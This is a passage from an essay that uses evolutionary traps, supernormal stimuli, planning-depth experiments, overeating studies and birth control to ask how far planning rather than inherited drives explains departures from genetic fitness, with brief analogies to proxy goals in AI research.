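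*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used a harder game. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and whoever gets four in a row wins. The researchers built a computer model of a human player. It scores a position by counting patterns on the board, which is quick but inaccurate. It then searches what could follow the most promising moves, drops moves that score badly and corrects its first scores. It also skips some patterns at random, as a distracted person would. The researchers fitted the model to 40 people's games, and it predicted 41% of the moves left out of the fitting, far more than chance.

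The fitted models searched four to six moves ahead, counting the opponent's moves, so only two or three were the player's own. Even this may be too high, because players described looking less far ahead, earlier studies found lower numbers, and the model often keeps searching after its choice of move is effectively fixed. Van Opheusden and colleagues add that a player's plan gets vaguer the further ahead it goes.

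Changes in planning depth are easier to trust than the estimate of depth itself. Depth rose when players had 20 seconds per move instead of five, although they played no better. It also rose with practice. Over five sessions, thirty people improved by about 90 points on Elo, the rating scale used in chess. The researchers attributed 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. *Searching for answers* (2023), a commentary on the study, places it in a long debate over whether experts mainly recognize patterns or look ahead.

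### Three or four alternatives

None of these experiments measured how many alternatives people consider. The Tibetan characters and the keys both came in pairs, so those games could not show whether people would consider a third option. Four-in-a-row offers up to 36 squares, and the model discards most of them early. That fits Barnett's view, but the search can still be large even if people consider only a few options at each step. Four candidates at each of five steps give 1,024 sequences, though nobody examines them all.

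Counting bits, or halvings of the options, gives a rough estimate of the share of the narrowing that heuristics do. On a game board, heuristics that cut 36 squares to four contribute about 3.2 bits, and picking one of the four takes two more, so their share is about 60%. It would be far higher in ordinary life, because a person could do thousands of things at any moment and almost none of them come to mind.

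However, a count of bits ignores how much each one matters. A woman deciding between two job offers uses a single bit, and it may determine which country she lives in. The experiments also suggest that search affects which moves people choose. When van Opheusden and colleagues removed parts of their model, it needed both the quick scoring of positions and the search to predict people's moves. Good search also depends on heuristics. *Selection vs Control*, an essay written in response to the 2019 paper on learned optimization, points out that a powerful search algorithm needs "smarts" about which option to evaluate next. A chess program that uses rules of thumb to choose which moves to examine is still searching.

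Commenting on Barnett's post, Wei Dai accepted for the sake of argument that heuristics directly produce most behavior. He argued that the selecting stage would still be the most important part, because it continuously trains those heuristics.

The scanner results suggest one way Dai could be right. Neuroscientists had associated prediction errors in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, with model-free learning. Daw and colleagues found that activity there also reflected model-based predictions, and more strongly in players whose choices showed more planning. They proposed that planning might supply some of the errors that train habits. The brain would then memorize the choices that planning favored and could repeat them later without planning again. Other explanations are possible, and the scanner measures blood oxygen, which can't show exactly where the signal comes from.

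The evidence from four-in-a-row is mixed. If searching trains heuristics, players' quick judgments of positions should improve with practice. Over five laboratory sessions, these judgments got slightly worse, although the players searched more deeply. The judgments did improve among 1,000 people who played a version of the game on their phones, but these players started with worse judgments and might have learned from winning and losing alone. Some habits also form without planning. Wood and colleagues note that repetition can begin with an attempt to reach a goal or with an unintended reaction. Dai's reply therefore seems right about some heuristics, but nobody has measured how many.

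### Actions and their consequences

Taking a contraceptive pill at the bathroom sink every morning counts as a habit by the standard of the student diaries. A woman may have chosen the pill after thinking about her career and savings, but that decision would not show up in an hourly diary.

Suppose a woman performs a million habitual actions during her fertile years, and each changes her expected number of children by a millionth of a child. She also makes four planned decisions: whom to marry, whether to take a job abroad, when to stop using contraception and whether to have another child. Each of these changes the expected number by half a child. Ignoring whether each effect is positive or negative, the habits add up to one child and the decisions to two. The planned decisions are 0.0004% of her actions but account for two thirds of the total effect.

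These numbers are invented, and adding them assumes that the causes don't interact, though they surely do. The example shows only that the two shares can differ greatly. A consequential decision may involve no planning. People conceive children after a drunken evening, and couples drift from dating to living together to marriage without ever comparing that life with another. A woman may also have her first child at the age her friends do.

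The diaries offer weak evidence that people depart from habit more often when something matters to them. On a five-point scale of importance to their personal goals, students rated habits 0.72 points lower than other actions. But an action that isn't a habit may still be unplanned. A student's goals are also a poor guide to her fitness, since she may consider passing an exam more important than meeting the man she later has children with.

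### What the laboratory leaves out

Diaries are likely to miss rare decisions. Suppose someone spends a total of ten hours over thirty years considering whether and when to have children. With sixteen waking hours a day, about one in 17,500 random prompts would catch them doing this. The 2025 study could collect at most 4,410 reports across all participants, so it would probably have missed every such moment even if all of them were planning their families carefully.

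The games have a different problem, since their players get quick feedback and can try again. In the game with the Tibetan characters, a player made the same kind of choice about 200 times and learned within seconds whether it had earned a reward. Most people choose a long-term partner only a few times, and it can take twenty years to learn how the choice turned out. They would have little experience from which to store values, so they might have to plan more than they do in the laboratory. Or they might copy their friends and parents, which none of these games allows. Reproductive decisions also involve another person, who has their own plans and drives. In Medical Xpress (2023), Wei Ji Ma, who worked on the four-in-a-row study, said it was crucial to connect planning in the laboratory to planning in real life.

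The experimenters also told players what to aim for, whether money or four pieces in a row, so the games can't show what people plan for when they choose their own goals.

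## Animals that lose fitness without planning

Evolutionary traps catch even animals that do little or no planning. National Geographic (2013) described a Cuban tree frog that tried to eat a Christmas light. Snapping at small bright things presumably helped the frog's ancestors eat, and Christmas lights are too recent for natural selection to have removed the response. The frog could make this mistake without comparing any options. Some animals lose all the offspring they would have had through similar mistakes.

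### How a trap forms

*Ecological and evolutionary traps* (Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman, 2002) introduced the term "evolutionary trap". A trap can arise because an animal choosing a nest site can't observe how many of its young will survive there, only something that correlates with survival, such as thick shrubs. Over many generations, animals that settled among thick shrubs left more descendants, until nearly all of them did so. If people then change the landscape so quickly that thick shrubs no longer correlate with survival, the animals still choose them. The shrubs are a proxy for fitness, much as redness was a proxy for doors in the maze example of Hubinger and colleagues.

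*A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence* (Robertson and Hutto, 2006) describes three ways the cues animals use to choose a habitat can stop matching how well they do there. The cue can get stronger while the habitat stays poor, for example when a replanting program thickens the shrubs. The habitat can also get worse while the cue stays the same. If foresters spray a wood against insects, birds that eat insects may still settle there because the leaves are green. Both changes happen at once if the spray also makes the leaves glisten and look fresher.

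An animal that can't tell a good place from a bad one will pick the bad one some of the time. Robertson and Hutto call this an equal-preference trap. In a severe trap, the animal prefers the bad place. To see how much the difference matters, suppose that a female leaves 1.2 surviving daughters in the good place and none in the bad one (the numbers are invented). If a fraction $p$ of females choose the bad place, the average number of daughters is

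$$\bar{w} = 1.2\,(1 - p)$$

The population shrinks if $p$ is more than one sixth. If females have no preference and both places are equally common, half of them choose wrongly and the average is 0.6. If 90% prefer the bad place, the average is 0.12. (This ignores the possibility that females in the good place do better when fewer others compete with them.)

Only a severe trap shows that a drive or heuristic steers an animal toward lower fitness, because an animal in an equal-preference trap may just have failed to notice a difference between the options. To demonstrate a severe trap, researchers need evidence that the animal prefers one option when two are available, and that it survives or reproduces less well with the one it prefers. If there is no better option, the animal is making the best of a bad situation. *How to disarm an evolutionary trap* (Robertson and Blumstein, 2019) takes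 these conditions from Schlaepfer and colleagues and from *Ecological Novelty and the Emergence of Evolutionary Traps* (Robertson, Rehage and Sih, 2013).

Many early claims failed this test. Researchers often counted the animals in each habitat and assumed that animals preferred the more crowded one, but dominant animals can also crowd a habitat by driving weaker ones into it. Robertson and Hutto examined 45 papers that claimed to show a trap in habitat choice or that others had cited as showing one. Eight had measured preference reasonably well, and only five met all the criteria. The evidence has improved since then. Robertson and Blumstein found 43 papers, covering 100 species, that showed animals preferring a worse option at least as much as a better one and measured the effect on survival or reproduction.

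### Beetles on beer bottles

The most famous trap involves very few animals. In *Beetles on the Bottle*, Gwynne and Rentz (1983) reported seeing male jewel beetles in Australia trying to copulate with "stubbies", short brown beer bottles. They suggested that the males were attracted to the color and to light reflected from small bumps on the glass, which resembled the beetles' pitted surface.

The two researchers then set four bottles side by side on open ground. According to KUNC's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013), two of the bottles attracted beetles within 30 minutes, and a total of six males mounted them. None left until the researchers moved them. One male elsewhere held on to his bottle while ants bit his genitals. In Live Science's *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles*, the researchers recall that ants dragged beetles away and that pieces of many beetles lay around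 the more attractive bottles.

The four-bottle test didn't offer males a female as an alternative, and it didn't measure how many matings they missed because of the bottles. Robertson and Blumstein say that males ignored fertile females nearby, which would make the trap severe. One of the researchers told Live Science that males can make an occasional mating error without much harm because sperm takes little to produce. That explanation seems right for a male who loses ten minutes, but not for one who stays on the bottle until ants kill him.

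### Supernormal stimuli

Males that merely confused bottles with females would probably divide their attention between the two, so confusion alone doesn't explain a preference for bottles. Biologists usually explain such preferences using the work of Niko Tinbergen, who tested animals with models in the mid-twentieth century. Herring gull chicks get food by pecking at a red spot on the parent's bill. When Tinbergen offered chicks various dummies, they pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a lifelike gull head. He also found that an oystercatcher would try to sit on a giant dummy egg rather than its own. An exaggerated cue that produces a stronger response than the natural one is called a supernormal stimulus.

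Selection acts on a response only in situations that animals encounter. If larger eggs tend to contain healthier chicks, favoring the largest egg works well as long as no egg is too large to sit on. A bird that also had an upper size limit would have gained nothing from it, so selection did not favor one. The bottle may have worked similarly, as a female of the right color that was larger than any real one.

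### Mayflies on a bridge

The best evidence comes from insects that look for water. Light reflected from a smooth, dark surface is polarized, meaning that it vibrates mostly in one direction. Many aquatic insects find water by looking for horizontally polarized light, which was reliable until people made other smooth, dark surfaces. *Attraction to water and polarization in dragonflies and damselflies* (Sandoval-Granillo, Ensaldo-Cárdenas et al., 2026) reports that natural water polarizes 30% to 70% of the light it reflects, while artificial surfaces commonly polarize 80% to 99%. Insects that prefer stronger polarization will therefore prefer an artificial surface, such as a road, to natural water.

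*Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?* (Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics, 1998) documents mayflies laying their eggs on asphalt instead of in water. Robertson and Hutto consider the study some of the strongest evidence for any trap, because the researchers ran choice experiments in the field and all the eggs laid on asphalt clearly die.

Szaz, Horvath and colleagues (2015), in *Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo*, studied a bridge over the Danube in northern Hungary. After mating, the females fly upstream, which makes up for the downstream drift of their eggs and larvae. At the bridge, the street lamps attracted them upward, and the asphalt under the lamps reflected horizontally polarized light. The researchers saw 13 mass swarms in the late summer of 2012 and 10 in 2013. About 99% of the dead mayflies on the road were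 female. Females that landed on the road laid their eggs immediately and died within about 15 minutes.

Szaz and colleagues placed polarized and unpolarized light sources of equal intensity above the river to compare their effects. They took 1,500 photographs, in which software identified about 150,000 mayflies. The polarized light attracted on average five to ten times as many as the unpolarized light, depending on the day. The lamps also attracted mayflies, since more females landed on the brightest patches of road even after dead mayflies had covered them so thickly that the surface stopped polarizing light.

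An adult of this species lives for a few hours. If a female lays all her eggs on the bridge instead of in the river below, she loses her entire reproductive output. She has never laid eggs before and won't live to see what becomes of them, so she can't learn from the outcome. It's also hard to see how planning could be involved.

### Turtles and lamps

Sea turtles hatch at night and crawl toward the light over the open horizon, which on a dark beach leads them to the ocean. Lamps behind the beach are brighter and lead them inland, where, according to Robertson and Blumstein, people or predators kill them or they die of exhaustion or dehydration. Adult females instead avoid lit beaches when they come ashore to lay eggs, so the lamps can keep them away from good nesting sites.

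Since the early 2000s, Florida's wildlife agency has promoted lamps that emit long wavelengths turtles cannot see, and shades that direct light downward. More than 83 coastal municipalities adopted its recommendations. Robertson and Blumstein report that these and other conservation measures led to a hundredfold increase in green turtle nests. Hatchlings saved by the new lamps probably do not account for most of that increase, since green turtles usually take decades to mature and the figure comes from a 2014 review. The lamps may have helped sooner by making beaches attractive to adult females again.

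### Birds that feed cuckoos

One species can also exploit another's response to a cue. A common cuckoo lays its egg in the nest of a smaller bird, such as a reed warbler. After hatching, the young cuckoo pushes the other eggs or chicks out of the nest, and the warblers feed it until it is much larger than they are. Parent birds respond to open mouths and begging calls, and the cuckoo's rapid calls resemble those of a whole brood. The warblers lose all the young in that nest and weeks in which they might have raised others.

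The common cuckoo fits the definition of a trap less well than the bridge does. Cuckoos and their hosts have evolved together for a long time, so there may have been no sudden change, although Robertson and Hutto allow for old traps while expecting most to be recent. Once the cuckoo has emptied the nest, the parents also have no chicks of their own to choose. They could abandon the nest and start again, but only if they could tell that something was wrong. The great spotted cuckoo is a clearer test of preference, because its chick often grows up beside the chicks of its host, the magpie. Biologists in Spain found that magpies gave the cuckoo chick more food than they gave their own chicks.

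### What happens when the cue changes

In the earlier example of the closed bridge, the consequences of a familiar route changed, and a driver who was planning switched at once. An experiment can also change only the cue and leave the consequences the same. Aquatic insects lay eggs on solar panels, which reflect polarized light as water does. Robertson and Blumstein describe an experiment that added a grid of non-polarizing white lines to a panel, after which three families of insects almost stopped being attracted to it. An insect that compared consequences would have avoided the panel without the grid too, since it was just as unsuitable for eggs. *Bioreplicated coatings for photovoltaic solar panels nearly eliminate light pollution* found a similar effect with covers that copied the surface texture of rose petals, which mayflies and horseflies mostly ignored.

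So an individual can lose all its fitness without planning. This means we can't conclude that people must be planning just because they fall so far short of the fitness they could achieve.

However, the animals' failures are narrower. A mayfly that treats asphalt as water can still behave sensibly in other ways. On the Danube bridge, young males looking for a place to molt avoided the asphalt and landed on pale concrete, much as they would normally land on the riverbank. A new kind of surface attracts egg-laying females only if it produces the same cue as water.

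The animals also don't try to preserve a trap. According to Robertson and Blumstein, the beetles' trap ended when the manufacturer removed the bumps from the bottles and males went back to mating with females. The beetles did not search for old bottles, whereas a couple who could no longer get one contraceptive might look for another. Sandoval-Granillo and colleagues mention male dragonflies that guard shiny artificial surfaces, but these dragonflies are chasing away rival males, as they would at a pond. Nothing suggests that they would oppose someone who repainted the surface, or try to undo it.

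### Populations that escape and populations that decline

A trap that destroys every clutch also creates strong selection against the response that leads animals into it. If a few females are less attracted to polarized light and their daughters inherit this, most of the next generation will descend from them. But Schlaepfer and colleagues point out that the population can go extinct if it falls below a critical size before it adapts. *How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps* (2012) models whether populations adapt in time and finds extinction more likely when people degrade existing habitat than when they add new habitat that is attractive but bad. In the model, rapid evolution may save many populations.

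Some real populations did not adapt in time. Robertson and Blumstein report that a trap wiped out a population of Edith's checkerspot butterfly. Another trap eliminated one of the last two populations of the Be'er Sheva fringe-fingered lizard after people planted trees in its habitat, which gave predators perches. Young African penguins still travel to cold water rich in chlorophyll, where overfishing has removed most of the once plentiful sardines and anchovies. South Africa's penguins have declined by 5.6% a year since 1978. Experimental fishing closures raised population growth by up to one percentage point a year, so the trap is probably only part of the problem.

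About half of the trapped species in Robertson and Blumstein's survey were threatened with extinction, compared with 12% of bird species and 41% of amphibian species. They acknowledge that traps may not be the cause, since researchers who mainly study rare species would find traps mainly in rare species anyway.

Selection on a preference doesn't always change it. In *Trapped by habitat choice*, Mortier and Bonte (2020) selected spider mites for their choice of host plant over ten generations. The mites chose cucumber over tomato at the start and still did at the end, by which time the choice had become maladaptive.

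Moths provide some evidence that animals can evolve to escape evolutionary traps. Sandoval-Granillo and colleagues cite work on moths that fly to light less readily, and suggest that natural selection may have favored them. They looked for a similar loss of attraction to polarized light in dragonflies and damselflies at four places in western Mexico. They measured artificial polarization by counting cars in satellite images, which showed from 0 to 257. At five sites in each place, they set out two trays that polarized light strongly and two that polarized it weakly, with water in one tray of each pair. If traps had selected against attraction to polarized light, insects from places with many cars should have visited the dry, strongly polarizing tray less.

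They found no clear difference between the places. Most of the nearby species showed no attraction to the trays. Sandoval-Granillo and colleagues suggest that traps may catch too few insects to matter, that selection may already have removed the susceptible ones, or that dragonflies also use other cues, such as temperature and smell. The study could easily have missed an evolutionary change, because it had only one place for each level of pollution and only six of the 136 insects recorded were female, although only females lay eggs.

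Learning can be faster than evolution, but it requires an animal to survive its mistake and notice the result. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* (2019) gives the example of a frog that leaves a pond after laying her eggs. If the pond dries out and her tadpoles die, she isn't there to see it, so she may use the same kind of pond again. Learning can also create a trap. Gannets learn to follow fishing boats for discarded fish, which are easy food for adults but unsuitable for chicks. The adults have no reason to stop because they keep getting rewarded.

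### Apes and crows

Some primates have learned to deactivate hunters' snares. Western scrub jays, which belong to the crow family, store food in places where they have learned that they will get no breakfast the next morning. It is still debatable how much planning this behavior involves, but apes and crows are not safe examples of animals that don't plan. The case that animals can diverge far from genetic fitness without planning should therefore depend on insects and newly hatched turtles.

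Being clever in one situation doesn't protect an animal in another. Magpies also belong to the crow family, and they feed cuckoos. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* notes that the most flexible species are not always the ones that escape, and mentions the human attraction to sugar and fat. (Researchers usually call such human cases "mismatch" and use "trap" almost exclusively for other species, according to *Evolution of the polycrisis*.)

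When apes plan, it seems to help them survive. A chimpanzee that disables a snare avoids losing a hand and perhaps dying. There is no good evidence that any ape has planned to avoid having offspring, and apes probably don't know that mating leads to birth. Without that knowledge, an ape that wanted sex but not an infant could not work out how to mate without having one.

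## Human drives in surroundings they were not selected for

Unlike apes, people know that sex leads to birth, and since Darwin they have been able to work out what would spread their genes. Hardly anyone has made spreading them a goal. In "Against Nature", an essay for Discover, the psychologist Steven Pinker rejects as obviously wrong a 1970s theory that people strive to spread their genes. People adopt unrelated children, take vows of celibacy and go without food to buy heroin.

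The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides proposed that organisms are adaptation executors rather than fitness maximizers. On this view, organisms act on the drives and heuristics they inherited, whether or not these still lead to offspring, instead of working out which actions would leave the most descendants. Pinker, who builds on their work, gives the example of birds that mate outside their pair. The linguist Derek Bickerton had written that such birds usually aim to make babies, while human adulterers usually try to avoid them. Pinker replies that the birds don't know sex leads to babies and that they want sex, just as the adulterers do.

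### Why people inherited drives and not a wish for fitness

In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, asks why humans don't want only to maximize their inclusive fitness. He thinks a creature with that single goal is possible in principle. It would eat because it knew that starving creatures leave no offspring, so it wouldn't need hunger, and it would give up candy as soon as candy stopped improving its fitness.

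No animal could observe how an action affects the later frequency of a gene. An animal that eats fruit in the fall stores fat, survives the winter, mates in spring and has young in summer. It can't trace that chain, but it can taste sugar immediately, so sweetness served as a proxy for fitness that it could act on. If animals that liked sweet things left more young, selection would favor that preference, and each animal could then learn where to find sweet things.

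Animals had been learning from rewards for millions of years before human ancestors could think through distant consequences. When those ancestors began to plan, they planned how to get what they already liked. Yudkowsky says a human engineer would have replaced the old rewards with a single goal and a list of facts about how to achieve it, such as that fatty food usually helps. Natural selection works by small changes to existing animals, so it was very unlikely to rebuild a brain that way.

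Yudkowsky argues that anyone who had pursued the single goal of maximizing inclusive fitness without detailed knowledge of what leads to reproductive success would have failed. Nobody had the concept of natural selection until less than two centuries ago, and biologists worked out inclusive fitness much later.

Our ancestors didn't need to know about genes to want descendants. They knew what grandchildren were and could have planned to have as many as possible. The number of surviving grandchildren is also a much better proxy for fitness than sweetness or sex. If people failed to pursue fitness only because they lacked the concept, one might expect them to have evolved to want grandchildren above all. One participant in an online discussion, who raised this objection, found that picturing a couple of grandchildren felt nicer than picturing none, but that picturing 100 felt worse. The same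 person's desire to read books had far more influence on an ordinary day than the desire for grandchildren.

A defender of the original explanation answered that selection could strengthen a wish for grandchildren only if some people already had the wish and acted on it, their plans worked better than the usual drives, and genes could vary the strength of the wish. The plans probably did not work much better. A woman planning for grandchildren had to predict events decades ahead, and disease or famine could intervene. Friends she made simply because she liked them might have done as much for her grandchildren as any plan. The objector thought selection would probably have favored a pure wish for grandchildren even in ancestral conditions, but nobody can test this.

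The objection does show that the missing concept can't be the whole explanation. The late arrival of reasoning and the reliance on simple cues can explain more, because a small advantage for planners would have taken many generations to change what people want. Even people who wanted grandchildren above all would be following a proxy for genetic fitness, since they might be just as happy with adopted grandchildren, or ignore a sister's children, who carry some of the same genes.

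### From blinking to curiosity

The commenter who compared evolution to AlphaGo under Sotala's post also pointed out that some drives fix behavior more narrowly than others. Blinking is among the most narrowly fixed, and it is hard to say whether it involves a goal or just a kind of timer. Altruism, the fear of death and the desire for knowledge are among the least, and leave people to work out almost everything for themselves.

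*Contra Dynomight On Sexy In-Laws*, another Astral Codex Ten post, describes what happens when a narrow mechanism fails. People with a rare condition called Ondine's curse stop breathing automatically. A patient may reason that she still needs oxygen and make herself breathe, but she can't do this while asleep and may die. Her planning serves a drive to stay alive, which humans evolved to have. The post presents her as maximizing fitness, but she might do the same at eighty with no relatives.

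Hunger is somewhere in the middle, and the same post describes three ways of acting on it. A person may grab a shiny red berry on sight, go to the fridge when her stomach hurts, or read about nutrition and eat a balanced diet to avoid a heart attack. The table compares hunger with other drives.

| Drive | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Blinking | The movement and roughly when to make it | Almost nothing |
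| Hunger | Which tastes appeal, and that eating brings relief | Where to get food and how to prepare it |
| Lust | Much of what attracts, and what kind of act satisfies | With whom, when, and whether to prevent pregnancy |
| Curiosity | That finding things out feels good | What to investigate and how |
| Concern for status | That other people's respect feels good | Whose respect to seek and how to earn it |

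Curiosity may belong partly with simple drives and partly with planning. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* proposes that curiosity directly motivates investigative behavior, some of it innate, and rejects the view that it is a desire for knowledge. That would explain how animals with no concept of knowledge can be curious. A rat that sniffs around a new cage may then be acting on a fairly narrow urge, but a physicist who spends ten years designing a telescope must be relying on much more than an urge to look around.

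The less a drive narrows a person's choice of action, the more planning can determine what they do. A drive that narrows 1,024 possible actions to 256 supplies two of the ten bits needed to pick one. The other eight can come from sources besides planning, such as imitation. A teenager who wants respect may copy his friends' clothes without comparing the consequences of wearing something else.

When planning does fill the gap, behavior can change very quickly. The commenter's example is the eradication of smallpox, which came after nearly all of human history had passed without anyone being able to eradicate a disease. The drives involved were curiosity, altruism and the fear of death, which had always existed, but people now understood disease well enough to make different plans. Sotala replied that people in the distant past would have understood the motive, since they had lost relatives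 to disease too, and that they might have celebrated the doctors as heroes.

Both points seem right, but a familiar motive can still affect fitness in unfamiliar ways. Fear of death and curiosity helped produce vaccines, which keep children alive. Curiosity also keeps some researchers in the laboratory through the years when they might have had children. The effect of a broad drive on fitness depends heavily on what people know and plan, while a narrow drive can reduce fitness with hardly any planning if the surroundings supply the wrong cue.

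### Food that people eat too much of

Pinker's essay in Discover argues that people overeat because their appetites evolved when food shortages were a constant risk and nobody had a ready supply of sugar. People could never get too much sweet, salty and fatty food then, so there was little selection for a strict upper limit on how much of it they wanted. Birds likewise never evolved an upper limit on the size of egg they find attractive.

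Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019), in *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, studied ten men and ten women, aged 31 on average, who lived in a hospital ward of the US National Institutes of Health for 28 days. In random order, the participants spent two weeks on mostly ultra-processed food, which manufacturers make largely from cheap industrial ingredients and additives, and two weeks on unprocessed food. The researchers matched the meals on the two diets for calories, sugar, fat, salt and fiber, among other things. They offered each person about twice as many calories as they needed and told them to eat as much or as little as they wanted.

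People ate 508 kcal a day more on the ultra-processed diet than on the unprocessed one. Nearly all of the extra came from carbohydrate and fat, while protein intake hardly changed. On average, they gained 0.9 kg in two weeks on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kg in two weeks on the unprocessed one.

Participants rated the two diets as about equally pleasant, so taste probably doesn't explain the difference in how much they ate. They ate the ultra-processed meals faster, perhaps because soft food is easier to chew and swallow, and this may have delayed the feeling of fullness. The solid food in that diet also had about 85% more calories per gram, although the two diets matched when drinks were included. People may also keep eating until they have enough protein, but Hall and colleagues calculated that this could explain at most about half of the difference.

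None of these explanations requires the eater to plan, or to be insensitive to calories. *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?* reanalyzes the meals from this trial and argues that people are sensitive to calories in energy-rich meals. *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, another reanalysis, argues that people show a "nutritional intelligence" when they eat unprocessed food. Hunger seems to regulate intake better with some foods than with others.

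The trial was also short. Daily intake fell by about 25 kcal with each day on the ultra-processed diet and by about 8 kcal with each day on the unprocessed diet. If both trends had continued linearly, the gap in intake would have closed about three weeks after the end of a diet period. We have no particular reason to expect linear trends, but *When Ultra-Processed Foods are Eaten* also warns against extrapolating from the trial to long-term weight.

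Later results are less dramatic. *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk*, a review of such trials, describes UPDATE, in which 55 overweight or obese people ate two diets that met British dietary guidelines. They lost 2% of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1% on the ultra-processed one. So people can lose weight on ultra-processed food, at least when someone designs the diet to meet health guidelines.

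Hall's trial doesn't demonstrate a severe trap by the standard biologists apply to animals. People received one diet at a time, so the trial couldn't show that they preferred the worse one, and it measured weight rather than survival or reproduction. The trials in the review lasted eight weeks at most, which is too short to measure effects on how many children people have.

Poor health doesn't always lower genetic fitness. If a man has three children and then dies at 65 of a heart attack caused by his diet, the diet probably didn't reduce the number of children he had, although he can no longer help with his grandchildren. Obesity can make it harder to conceive, but so can being underweight, and a reliable food supply keeps children alive. Without data on births, it isn't clear whether abundant cheap calories reduce the average number of surviving children.

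Harm to fertility may also have little effect on people who plan their families. Suppose a couple has a 20% chance of conceiving each month, so they wait five months on average. Obesity lowers the chance to 15% and raises the wait to 6.7 months. If they want two children, each arrives a little later and they still have two. Now suppose another couple never limits births. Over 20 years, with 24 months for each pregnancy and the infertile period after it, they would have

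$$\frac{240}{24 + 5} \approx 8.3 \quad\text{births before the change, and}\quad \frac{240}{24 + 6.7} \approx 7.8 \quad\text{after it.}$$

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the couple that doesn't plan has half a birth fewer because of obesity, while the couple that plans has the same number of births as it would without obesity.

### Drugs, pornography and screens

Addictive drugs bypass the usual cues. The brain makes its own opiates as painkillers, and heroin acts on the same system without any injury or achievement to set it off. A person may try heroin without any planning, because a friend offers it. Once addicted, she may constantly plan how to get money and find a dealer, but this planning serves a motive that the drug created or strengthened.

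Drugs probably reduce some people's fitness a great deal. A fatal overdose at 22 prevents any later children, and long-term opioid use can suppress sex hormones. But an addict may also forget to take contraceptive pills, so addiction could lead to births that she would otherwise have prevented. A good estimate would compare how many children addicts have over their lifetimes with how many similar people have who never became addicted. Similar people are hard to find, because those who become addicted often differ from others beforehand.

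Even if addiction greatly reduces the number of children addicts have, it may have little effect on the population average. If each addict had one fewer child because of addiction, and one person in fifty became addicted, the average would fall by 0.02 children per person. This is much smaller than the fall in birth rates during the demographic transition, so drugs are a better example of how a drive can misfire than of why modern families are small.

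Pornography is closer to the case of the beetle that tries to mate with a bottle. Before photography, as Pinker's Discover essay points out, an image of an attractive body could only come from light reflecting off a real one, so responding to the image was a good way to find a mate. People still respond when the image is on a screen, and the response takes no planning.

*Contra Dynomight On Sexy In-Laws* observes that porn sites show plenty of attractive people having sex but nobody finding a rich doctor for their daughter to marry. A good match for a daughter also increases fitness, but the post conjectures that parents pursue it by reasoning from a vague wish for her to do well, which gives pornographers no specific cue to imitate. This fits the range of human drives well, since drives that respond to a particular sight or taste should be the easiest to satisfy with a substitute.

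It is unclear by how much pornography lowers birth rates. A couple who have sex less often because of it may still have the two children they wanted. The effect would be larger if pornography kept people from looking for a partner. But being without a partner may also lead people to watch more pornography, so a correlation between pornography and childlessness wouldn't show which caused the other. An experiment would have to change people's access to pornography for years and then count births.

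Screens appeal to several drives at once. Pinker suggests that films hold our attention because it was once useful to watch the emotional struggles of people we dealt with every day. Sotala traces the appeal of computer games to old desires for stories, company and a feeling of competence. A man who plays games every evening meets fewer women than he would if he went out, but not fewer than if he stayed home with a book. He may also meet his wife through a dating app. As with food and pornography, the effect on the number of children he has depends on what he would have done instead, which can't be inferred from his hours of screen time.

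### The eater and the maker

A woman eating ice cream in front of the television may be doing almost no planning, but the company that made the ice cream did a great deal. According to *Position statement on nutrition therapy for overweight and obesity*, from a Brazilian obesity association, ultra-processed foods combine large amounts of sugar and fat in a way that natural unprocessed foods do not, and manufacturers add flavor enhancers and colorings to make them more appealing. Other people therefore did part of the planning behind her overeating, including those who designed the freezer, arranged the deliveries and chose the advertisement.

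The makers wanted her money, perhaps for reasons as ordinary as paying the rent or impressing a boss, and weren't trying to reduce her fitness. The manufacturers of the Australian beer bottles hadn't thought about beetles at all, but an ice cream company does think about its customers' tastes and can use what it learns to make the next flavor harder to resist. In that respect it is more like the cuckoo, whose chick's begging call works on warblers. But a company can change its recipe within months, whereas selection took many generations to produce the cuckoo's call.

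Not all of this requires foresight. A company could work like selection by trying many recipes without understanding them and keeping whichever sold best. Real companies presumably combine this with planning. Some people may also buy processed food because they have compared prices. In Hall's trial, the ingredients for ultra-processed meals cost $106 a week, against $151 for unprocessed ones.

The effect of removing planning therefore depends on whose planning is removed. If only the eater stopped comparing consequences, she would probably eat more ice cream, because thinking about her weight is one of the things that keep her from having a second bowl. But there would be no ice cream if its makers had never been able to plan.

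## How birth control lowers fertility

Birth control is the clearest human example of planning that lowers fitness, because couples who use it know that sex can lead to a child and act on that knowledge to avoid one. By contrast, people who eat too much ice cream seldom want to gain weight. The amount of planning that birth control takes varies a lot. Some couples have to think about it every time they have sex, while others made a single decision ten years ago.

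### Natural fertility

To see what birth control does, we need to know roughly how many children people have without it. The French demographer Louis Henry called fertility "natural" when couples don't change their behavior according to how many children they already have. This includes couples who deliberately abstain from sex for a year after every birth to protect the baby's milk supply, but not couples who stop having sex after their fifth child to limit their family. So a population with natural fertility may still do a good deal of planning and may have far fewer births than are biologically possible.

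Demographers often use the Hutterites, religious farming communities in the United States and Canada, as their reference population. The Hutterites rejected contraception and held property in common, so an extra child cost its parents little. Hutterite women who married in the early twentieth century had more than ten children on average. This was still below the biological maximum, because they usually married in their twenties and breastfed their babies.

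### Splitting the birth rate into factors

In the late 1970s, the demographer John Bongaarts devised a formula for the factors that affect births directly. Income or schooling can change the birth rate only by changing one of these factors. Bongaarts (2015), in *Modeling the fertility impact of the proximate determinants*, gives the original version as

$$\text{TFR} = \text{TF} \times C_m \times C_c \times C_a \times C_i$$

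TFR is the total fertility rate, and TF is the maximum, which is the number of births women would average if nothing held births down. It is usually around 15. Each $C$ is a number between 0 and 1 that shows what proportion of births remains after one factor has had its effect:

- $C_m$ is for partnership. It is 1 if all women live with a partner throughout their childbearing years, and it falls when they marry late or separate.
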